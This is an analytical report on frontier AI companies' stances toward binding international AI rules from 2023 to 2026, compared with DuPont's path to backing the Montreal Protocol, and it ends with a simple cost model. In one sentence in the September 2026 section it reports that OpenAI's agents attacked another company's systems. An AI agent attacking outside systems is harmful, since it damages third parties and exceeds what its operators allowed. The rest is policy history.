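# When frontier AI companies come to favor binding international rules

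## Binding international rules and what AI companies have said about them since 2023

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers. The laws that apply to them are mostly national or local, and much of their safety work rests on voluntary commitments. No treaty limits which models they may train. Their leaders have talked about international oversight on and off for years. OpenAI called for it in 2023, but by 2025 the company was arguing for light rules and a race with China. In 2026, several company heads began to ask for limits again.

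Most of what AI companies asked for in 2026 was national law or shared standards. A company can want those and still oppose a treaty, so it matters what each company said, to whom, and whether anyone could enforce it.

### What makes a rule international and binding

A treaty binds states, which then apply it to companies by writing its terms into domestic law and giving a regulator the power to refuse a license, levy a fine or shut a facility. Both the treaty and the domestic law are necessary. Countries that pass similar laws without a treaty can each repeal their own as soon as a rival pulls ahead, and a treaty that leaves companies out changes little for the people training models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, shows how companies can be left out. It binds the states that ratify it but gives them wide choice in how they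 apply its principles to private firms.

A binding international rule is an obligation that states accept by treaty or an equivalent legal instrument and impose on the companies under their jurisdiction. The most concrete draft for frontier AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers at this nonprofit think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition of states led jointly by the United States and China.

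The draft would bar companies from training a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. A company could train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only if it declared the run and accepted monitoring. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly twenty times the upper limit, so no company could lawfully train another frontier model. Companies would also have to keep any group of AI chips equivalent to more than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a data-center chip from 2022, in a declared facility open to verification. They would have to stop research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on getting the same capability from far less computation. They could keep selling their existing models.

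The MIRI draft calls for a halt, but a treaty could instead commit states to requiring testing before release or a waiting period between models. The draft is useful here mainly because it specifies what company statements tend to omit: which states are bound, at what threshold the obligation starts, who checks compliance, and what a company has to stop doing.

### Four steps of support

Company statements fall along a scale of four steps, from the least demanding to the most.

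1. Voluntary standards. Companies promise to test, report or hold back, and no authority can compel them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed commitments of this sort, among them Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) and China's Zhipu.
2. Binding national law. A legislature sets the duty and a regulator or court enforces it, inside one country.
3. Common rules among allied states. Several governments, in practice the United States and other democracies, hold their companies to the same obligations.
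4. Binding rules that include China. The MIRI draft belongs here.

The scale measures both how binding a rule is and how widely it applies, and a statement can be strong on one and weak on the other. A call for "global standards" that nobody has to obey belongs at the bottom of the scale, even though it sounds more ambitious than a call for an act of Congress.

### 2023 to 2025

OpenAI started near the top of the scale. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee for binding national law. He proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI efforts above a certain level of capability, along with safety standards and independent audits. He also urged the United States to lead on international rules, citing as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into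 weapons.

Six days later Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, published a post on the governance of superintelligence. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced systems, with the authority to inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict deployment. They suggested that companies could start voluntarily and individual countries could follow. They also warned against applying similar standards to technology far below the threshold, and wanted the public to set the limits of powerful systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

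An authority with those powers would need a treaty, and one that covers every effort above a threshold would have to cover China's. So the post describes, at least in outline, binding rules that include China. But it contains no draft, date or offer to accept such rules before rivals do. At the end of that May, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not include any specific rules.

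By 2025 OpenAI's requests to Washington had changed. In March it sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, with relief from the growing number of state AI laws, and justified this as a way to stay ahead of China. In May Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency two years earlier, returned to the Senate for a Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style process of prior government approval would be, Altman answered that it would be disastrous.

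Anthropic did not move as far. It backed state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, first in California and New York and then, in early 2026, in Illinois. Amodei also publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to preempt, or override, state AI laws at the national level when Congress had no law to replace them. The state rules Anthropic supported were binding but modest, and each applied only within one state.

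### June and July 2026

The change is easiest to date from June 10, 2026, when Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Axios covered the same day in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that the United States should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model above a threshold of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the system, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and said it would back the proposal with substantial money.

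All of that is binding national law, but the international part of the essay is looser. Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and coordinates safety rules so that companies face compatible standards. He would let other countries join once they met the coalition's terms, ideally all of them eventually. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs and could drop the common standard when it liked, so the proposal falls short of a binding international rule. China appears in the essay mainly as a country to keep chips from.

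In July, an employee petition called "Pacing the Frontier" popularized the term *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees signed the petition and counts it among the forerunners of what OpenAI's leaders later proposed. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them, reports that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. Wang had coined the term *pacing*. The petition is not placed on the scale because it does not commit any company to anything, but chief executives were using its vocabulary within two months.

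### September 2026

On September 12, Amodei adopted the word, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-part plan, and each part calls for action by a different party.

The first part concerns embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-level access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents. Anthropic immediately made a voluntary commitment to this and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies through binding national law. Under the heading of democratic coordination, Amodei then asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping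 where the law is an obstacle. This points toward common rules among allied states, although the agreement would be among companies. The last part is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with attention to verification.

Amodei's call for talks with authoritarian states was new. His June essay, three months earlier, had described a coalition to outcompete them. He still held that aim in November, when he restated his position and asked Washington to pursue coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls. He did not ask for a treaty, and an "attempt to coordinate" could lead to a binding agreement, a hotline or no result at all.

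Other company heads responded quickly. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the direction. None of the three took on a particular obligation by doing so. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as self-regulatory.

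On September 21, OpenAI set out its own international program in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Its two main proposals to governments were a mechanism to make national and international frontier standards complement each other, and common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. Such standards would become binding rules only once states enacted them.

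Two days later Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, Amodei by video. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. He asked for international AI standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents. Amodei said that managing the risks was a global task, bigger than any one company. Both promised to slow down when they saw a threat. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week or so since their first calls to pace frontier AI development.

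The Security Council is one of the few bodies that can bind every state without a new treaty, but neither man's reported requests included using that power. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States, whose consent would matter most, "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. But during a Chinese state visit the same month, his administration took steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with Beijing, which Amodei later applauded. A hotline doesn't oblige companies to do anything, but it is an arrangement between the two governments whose agreement any rule at the top of the scale would need.

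On September 29, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which, in VandeHei and Allen's account, the labs would police themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with advocating industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Although the White House hosted it, the accord does not have the force of law and has no foreign parties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected on September 17 to leaving policing of the industry to Amodei and his peers, while agreeing with him that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom.

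### November 30, 2026

Two months later, Congress had passed nothing. On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the heads of the three leading American labs made statements within hours of one another. They asked for quite different things, but press coverage treated the statements as a single plea for regulation.

Addressing legislators, Amodei outlined a frontier AI law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build its own successors, making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and it would pace the advance of capabilities more generally. For pacing, he now preferred capability thresholds to caps on computing power, with a qualified agency to block models that reach a threshold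 without matching safeguards. The government could stop an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's essay, fairly describes the combination as close to a license to train, which resembles what Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

This is the strongest request for binding rules that any of the companies made in 2026, but it is for national law. Amodei wants a federal statute to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states can exceed, and Parekh notes that he means his principles for other countries' laws too. Similar laws in many countries would narrow the gaps between them but create no obligations between countries. Amodei also ruled out a MIRI-style treaty because he considers a pause or stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

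OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman addressed to other labs, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules are needed so that careful labs do not fall behind. If the pause set OpenAI back as much as they say, it is better evidence of sincerity than the post itself. But Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, and Parekh finds no role for government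 in the text. The post remains a proposal for voluntary standards, without the inspector that OpenAI included in its 2023 post.

Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right. His statement has the widest reach of the three and is the only one that supports an agreement among states as such, but it is also the least specific. It is compatible with either a treaty obligation with thresholds and inspectors or a line in a summit communiqué.

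Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview the same week that there was no path forward without regulation, but he did not commit to a particular kind. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

The 2026 request with the most legal force was for national law only, while those with the widest reach had little or no force. By early December, no company head had asked for a treaty that would bind their own company. Amodei comes nearest, since he wants enforceable law and coordination with China, but he has not asked for that coordination to be enforceable.

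### Positions by company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said enough to show their positions at least roughly, but the other companies' positions are harder to determine. Musk supported Amodei's September plan only in general terms. Nvidia, which sells the chips, matters because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. That dispute is about trade and openness, and it does not establish what Huang would think of a safety treaty. In the table, "no clear position found" means only that the statements described above do not establish a company's position, though it may well have one.

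| Company | What its leaders have asked for or backed, to early December 2026 | Step of support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A US law with mandatory tests, embedded evaluators and power to block training; coordination among democracies and with China (Amodei) | Binding national law; coordination beyond that, but no treaty |
| OpenAI | Limits on capability that labs agree among themselves (Constantin); international standards under US leadership (OpenAI) | Voluntary standards, with international reach |
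| Google DeepMind | A global pact on human control of AI (VandeHei and Allen) | International in reach; binding force not specified |
| Microsoft | Regulation of some kind (VandeHei and Allen) | No clear position found on international rules |
| SpaceXAI | The general direction of Amodei's September plan (Karpf) | No clear position found on binding rules |
| Meta | The voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024 | No clear position found on binding rules |
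| Nvidia | Opposed to Amodei on China and open-source AI (Parekh) | No clear position found on binding rules |
| Chinese developers | The voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024, in Zhipu's case | No clear position found on binding rules |

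## How DuPont came to support a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic circuits. DuPont, an American chemical company that sold them under the name Freon, was the world's largest producer. After resisting regulation for twelve years, it came out in favor of an international agreement to limit CFCs in September 1986. Governments adopted one, the Montreal Protocol, a year later. Unlike the AI companies so far, DuPont asked for a treaty that would bind its own business, though a much milder one than governments adopted. Historians disagree about why it did so.

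### The loss of the aerosol market

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground, cause skin cancer and damage crops. This was still a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

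DuPont had more than half of US capacity to produce CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study for which DuPont officials gave their time. DuPont and other producers paid for academic research into the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results before acting. In a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, the company promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Its critics would often repeat this promise.

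Consumers acted before regulators did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFC propellants. Other companies followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Almost every American company had switched by the time the government acted, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). The US Environmental Protection Agency's chronology, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), dates the federal ban on CFC propellants to March 1978. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed bans too. Most of Europe did not, and ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

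Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US producers lost roughly 20% of the world market. They attribute the loss to the unilateral US ban, though some of it must have come from shoppers who had already stopped buying aerosol cans. American producers now had excess factory capacity and could not raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont gave its large customers heavy discounts to keep them.

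### The substitute research that stopped

DuPont's chemists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s. Most were either HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone than CFCs, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Every candidate was either too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. Edward Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of ozone protection, described the company's view in a reply printed in Grist (2011). In 1979 DuPont reported that the replacements were possible in principle, but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research.

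In October 1980, near the end of the Carter administration, EPA proposed to extend CFC regulation beyond aerosols. DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The group proved hardly necessary, because the Reagan administration had little interest in new environmental rules and the National Academy of Sciences soon cut the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%. Because the industry no longer expected regulation, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes and, by Parson's account, the other producers did the same within a year.

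### The lawsuit against the regulator

In its 1980 notice, EPA wrote that CFC emissions were a significant and growing threat to health, and that only substantial reductions would be acceptable in the long term. The Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate any substance that, in the agency's judgment, might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer and so endanger the public. In November 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA, arguing that the agency had already made that judgment and therefore had to regulate.

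In NRDC's *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*, the lawyer who brought the case against EPA recalls being surprised that the agency wanted to negotiate, which it did because a small group of its officials was alarmed about CFCs. The industry alliance joined the case as a defendant in March 1985, so the producers could follow the settlement talks. A federal judge approved the settlement on May 17, 1986. It required EPA to propose rules, or justify having none, by May 1, 1987, and to reach a final decision that November. The court later moved these deadlines to December 1987 and August 1988.

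The order did not tell EPA what to decide, but anyone could challenge the decision in the appeals court. If EPA chose not to regulate, it would have to defend that choice despite its own past statements about the danger. Colson (1987), in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, a State Department legal memo, judged that a refusal to regulate would not hold up in court, even though courts defer heavily to agencies. Colson was less definite about whether weak rules would. The suit therefore made some regulation very likely and set a date for it, but left open how strict it would be.

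For DuPont this was a regulatory threat, meaning the chance, as a company sees it, that its own government will impose a stricter rule if states do not agree on an international one. The threat had faded in 1980 but was now back, with a judge supervising the schedule.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's own assessment

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply every southern spring since at least 1981. No model had predicted a loss so fast or large. Researchers argued for the next two years over whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible, but the word "hole" had an immediate effect on the public and governments. By the spring of 1986 environmental groups wanted immediate cuts, and EPA officials said that only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from accumulating.

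Through 1983, DuPont could fairly tell its critics that CFC output was not growing, because world production had stayed below its 1974 peak. By the mid-1980s, however, demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the demand lost from spray cans, and the industry expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely.

In June 1986 two DuPont employees modeled how growing production of these chemicals would affect the ozone layer. Joe Steed was a chemical physicist and environmental manager in the Freon division, and Mack McFarland was an atmospheric scientist the company had hired a few years earlier. Their models and assumptions were close to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Growing production caused significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They concluded that the world should hold production at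 its existing level, and senior management agreed. Their result did not depend on the ozone hole, which the models of the time could not explain.

Steed was also following the politics, and he and Kevin Fay, the director of the industry alliance, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Because one of the two scientists behind the assessment also held this view, it is hard to separate the influence of science on the decision from that of politics.

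### What DuPont supported in September 1986

DuPont waited until the alliance had cautiously accepted some limit on CFC growth in August, then did the same in a letter and position statement dated September 26. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's Freon division, still maintained in the statement that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But he conceded that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth, and might not be able to for decades, so "it now would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" in the meantime. DuPont therefore supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on the ozone layer that 34 countries had agreed on in March 1985.

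Glas gave no figure for the limit and proposed no reduction. But he insisted that the limit be international, arguing that the problem was global and that controls raised questions of trade and fairness between countries. He wanted any further US regulation to be consistent with international agreements. In other words, DuPont wanted its rivals at home and abroad to bear the same obligations it did.

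DuPont was asking for a treaty, but it offered only to stop increasing its production of ozone-depleting chemicals. When discussion turned to ending production altogether, its officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted 10.

In the statement, Glas wrote that, given the right incentives, DuPont could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years. He called this a lengthy lead time, but EPA and environmental groups took it as an admission that a phase-out was feasible. They had interpreted a DuPont presentation at an EPA workshop that year in a similar way. The company's representative explained that the alternatives could never compete with cheap CFCs, and the NRDC lawyer in the audience concluded that they would compete well once CFCs were gone. Parson says that DuPont had done no research since 1979, so it was giving the same message to an audience that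 had changed.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. They eventually and reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at a level that left room for further growth.

### The treaty of September 1987

Formal negotiations began in December 1986, with the United States asking for a 95% reduction. The administration nearly abandoned that position. Records that the National Security Archive (2024) obtained and published show that in early 1987, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments tried to reopen the scientific case and block deep cuts. Two arguments helped defeat them. In May, the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially skeptical, calculated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would bring benefits worth about 100 times its cost, mostly by preventing deaths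 from skin cancer. The State Department warned that without a treaty, the courts would probably force EPA to restrict American producers alone. NRDC's lawyer says that even Attorney General Edwin Meese, who was not an ally of the treaty's supporters in the cabinet, thought US companies would be worse off without an agreement. President Reagan sided with the State Department and EPA in June.

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and required a 20% cut by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999, for a total of 50%. Developing countries got a ten-year exemption. NRDC's David Doniger estimated that this and other loopholes would bring the real reduction closer to 35%.

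DuPont had not asked for the treaty's 50% cut. Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quotes a company spokeswoman as saying that the reductions were unnecessary because there was no imminent hazard. Parson describes American producers as furious because they had accepted the need for some mild control and felt that governments were punishing them for it. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont still came to support the protocol because it expected a faster phase-out under US law otherwise. Its support also depended on assurances that no provision would give European producers an advantage.

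In December 1987, EPA met its court deadline by proposing domestic rules. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that they mirrored the treaty's 50% cut by 1998. EPA had earlier spoken of an 85% cut. For a few months, then, DuPont had the kind of international rule a company in its position might hope for, one that was milder than the domestic rule it feared and also covered its competitors.

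### The phase-out decision of March 1988

On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions in emissions. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an expert group whose findings NASA published, reported that ozone had already fallen outside Antarctica too, by 1.7 to 3% over the northern hemisphere and by up to 6% there in winter. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and management accepted in less than a week. On March 24 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

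The announcement was bold in some respects but not in others. DuPont set no timetable, as Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* pointed out a month later, though the company soon spoke of the turn of the century. It also expected other producers to follow. Its vice-president for external affairs had argued that if DuPont did not publicly withdraw from the business, another producer would, and would get the credit. But company officials thought replacements for key uses were at least five years away, according to Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont was also ahead of its own government, since EPA's administrator did not call for a complete phase-out until September, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports.

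Falkner argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont's change of position split the international business coalition, which gave governments room to tighten the treaty. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for most CFCs up to 1996.

### What DuPont did not foresee

Once DuPont had committed to substitutes, it wanted rules that came quickly and then did not change. In 1991 its executives even encouraged the EPA to speed up the CFC timetable, but the company could not control the process it had helped to start.

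Around 1990 Congress put a windfall profits tax on CFCs. Prices were bound to rise as supplies shrank, and the tax took part of the gain that would otherwise have gone to DuPont and the other remaining producers. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with substitutes called HCFCs. But these still contain some chlorine, and in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 Congress limited them and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. HFCs, the chlorine-free alternative, proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down too.

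Customers hurt DuPont's business most, by finding alternatives to fluorinated chemicals. DuPont had expected to lose sales for spray cans and some foam, but not for electronics, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Electronics manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, but companies such as AT&T and Nortel found that they could use other solvents or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to Falkner, while the chemical industry was still looking for a replacement to sell. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. So did most German makers of household refrigerators, after a Greenpeace campaign. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the old uses had moved to fluorinated chemicals of the kind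 DuPont sells.

DuPont did benefit in some ways. The treaty's members rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology, American lobbying kept HCFCs legal for decades in large air conditioners, and the chemical companies kept most of the refrigerant market. But a company that asks for a treaty also gives others a way to tighten the rules, and in this case they did so repeatedly.

### Why DuPont changed its position

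Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont was mainly pursuing its economic interest under the threat of regulation. The two most common CFCs had become commodities with thin margins. The replacements needed difficult chemistry and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could make them. DuPont was well placed to be one of them, and the new chemicals were projected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the old. Buyers could afford this because the gas was a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost, but none would pay it voluntarily. Only governments could create the market, by restricting the cheaper CFCs everywhere. The new chemicals were a substitute in the sense used in this report, a product that a company can sell profitably once a rule restricts its old one.

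The incentive was real, but it is less certain that it drove the decision, because DuPont did not act like a company in a hurry to sell substitutes. It objected to the 50% cut in 1987 and was still defending CFCs in March 1988. Parson argues that the technical breakthroughs came only after that, and that the threat of regulation produced them. He rejects the claim that DuPont had a secret breakthrough in 1986, which he traces to a 1993 article that relied on executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. That article seems to be an earlier one that Maxwell co-wrote. The 1997 study does not repeat the claim and credits DuPont with only limited progress.

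The estimates from the period mostly support Parson:

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Price or cost compared with CFCs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | DuPont, as Parson summarizes it (Grist) | At least 2 times | 10 years of research |
| September 1986 | Glas, for DuPont | Not given | Roughly 5 years |
| 1987 | Expert team working for EPA (Andersen and colleagues) | 3 to 5 times | Not given |
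| September 1987 | DuPont spokeswoman (Los Angeles Times) | 2 to 5 times | 5 to 7 years |
| March 1988 | DuPont officials (Los Angeles Times) | Not given | At least 5 years for key uses |
| Undated projection | Reported by Maxwell and Briscoe | 5 to 10 times | Not given |

In both 1986 and 1988, DuPont expected substitutes to be five years away, which suggests that it was not holding back a breakthrough. Its spending is consistent with this. Accounts of what it spent in the 1970s differ. Falkner gives $70 million for the second half of the decade, while the company's spokeswoman said in 1987 that the total was $15 million. Falkner also reports that after the treaty DuPont committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. By 1989 DuPont was planning to start commercial production of one important HFC at the end of 1990, well ahead of its own forecasts.

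The timing of a ban can reconcile the profit motive with DuPont's protests. A company with no substitutes to sell yet would gain little from a rapid ban but could profit from a slow one, which fits DuPont's preference for a transition of 20 to 30 years. On this reading, the threat of regulation led DuPont to support a treaty in 1986, and the prospect of substitutes kept that step from looking ruinous.

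Drawing on more than 35 interviews, Haas (1992) argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that scientists played the leading role. In his account, an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted CFCs regulated, persuaded both the US government and DuPont, whose actions then changed everyone else's choices. DuPont's two turns closely followed two scientific assessments, and McFarland took part in both. But DuPont drew very different conclusions from the science at different times. Falkner notes that the panel's March 1988 report did not dictate any particular policy, and most of the industries that used CFCs continued to defend the existing treaty after reading it.

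In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas maintained that DuPont's position had evolved with the best available science. Another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the phase-out decision. That may be true of that week, since the company had already been moving toward substitutes for two years. Heckert's claim that DuPont acted as soon as hard evidence appeared is less convincing. In the autumn of 1987, research aircraft found strong evidence over Antarctica that chlorine was destroying the ozone, yet months later he was still telling senators that no dramatic cut was necessary.

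Greenpeace quotes the same letter in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study that describes the company's strategy as denial, then delay, then an effort to dominate the market for replacements while selling old products to poorer countries. It also quotes Glas on the "tremendous market potential" that regulation would open up. The record of delay is hard to dispute, but Greenpeace treats the outcome as something DuPont planned. The company's losses in electronics, aerosols and HCFCs suggest that any such plan only partly worked.

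Falkner focuses more on what business did after 1987, when governments depended on companies to find out what was technically possible. He concludes that the CFC industry never had a win-win solution. It could delay regulation or help shape it, and by the late 1980s shaping it was the better option. He also notes that CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987. The company could therefore absorb the losses if it made the wrong decision about them.

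The original patents on CFCs had expired by about 1950, so the popular explanation that DuPont turned against CFCs in 1986 because its patents were about to expire is wrong. General Motors, DuPont's partner in developing CFCs, patented them soon after 1928, and US patents then lasted 17 years. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. Andersen and colleagues report a cruder version of the story among people who denied the science and claimed that producers had invented the ozone problem to sell new chemicals. The lack of patent protection did make CFCs easier for competitors to produce, which helped to keep margins thin, but that had been true for over thirty years by 1986.

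### The conditions present in 1986

These conditions were in place when DuPont announced its support for a treaty. The documentary evidence is strongest for the first four. The main dispute is over how much weight to give the substitutes.

1. Regulatory threat. A court had set EPA a deadline, EPA officials were talking about an 85% cut, and the industry's own lobbyist expected strict domestic rules.
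2. A loss from acting alone. US producers had given up roughly 20% of the world market after the aerosol ban, while their European rivals kept selling.
3. Public alarm. Scientists outside the industry had found a large and unexpected change in the atmosphere, and people reacted before anyone had proved the cause.
4. Evidence from inside the company. DuPont's own scientists told management that continued growth would do serious damage.
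5. A weak and dispensable business. Prices had been flat for a decade, and CFCs brought in about 2% of the company's revenue.
6. A substitute in prospect. DuPont knew which chemicals might replace CFCs and was better placed than most to make them, but it could not sell them at a profit until a rule restricted the old ones.
7. Customers who could pay. CFCs made up a small part of the cost of most products that used them.
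8. Few producers and an open negotiation. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the business, and the Vienna Convention gave governments a place to agree on rules that would cover nearly all of them.
9. Managers used to dealing with regulators. Irving Shapiro, the lawyer who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, had taught the company to help write laws that it could not stop, and it had already done so with the main federal laws on toxic substances and hazardous waste.

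## A simple model of when a company gains from being bound

DuPont faced nine favorable conditions at once in 1986, so we cannot tell from its history alone how much each one mattered. A small model helps separate their effects. It compares what a company expects to be worth under an international rule with what it expects to be worth if states never agree on one.

### The comparison a company makes

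Suppose a company's leaders can estimate what the company would be worth in three possible futures: V0 with no rule, VD under a strict domestic rule that binds the company but not its foreign rivals, and VR under a binding international rule that covers those rivals too. The leaders also estimate the regulatory threat, p.

Without a treaty, the company gets VD with probability p and V0 with probability 1 − p. It therefore prefers the international rule when:

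VR > p × VD + (1 − p) × V0

Most companies would presumably like no rule best and a rule that binds only them least, so that V0 > VR > VD. For such a company, the condition becomes a threshold for p:

p > (V0 − VR) / (V0 − VD)

The top of the fraction is what the company gives up by accepting the international rule, and the bottom is what it would lose under the domestic one. All the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

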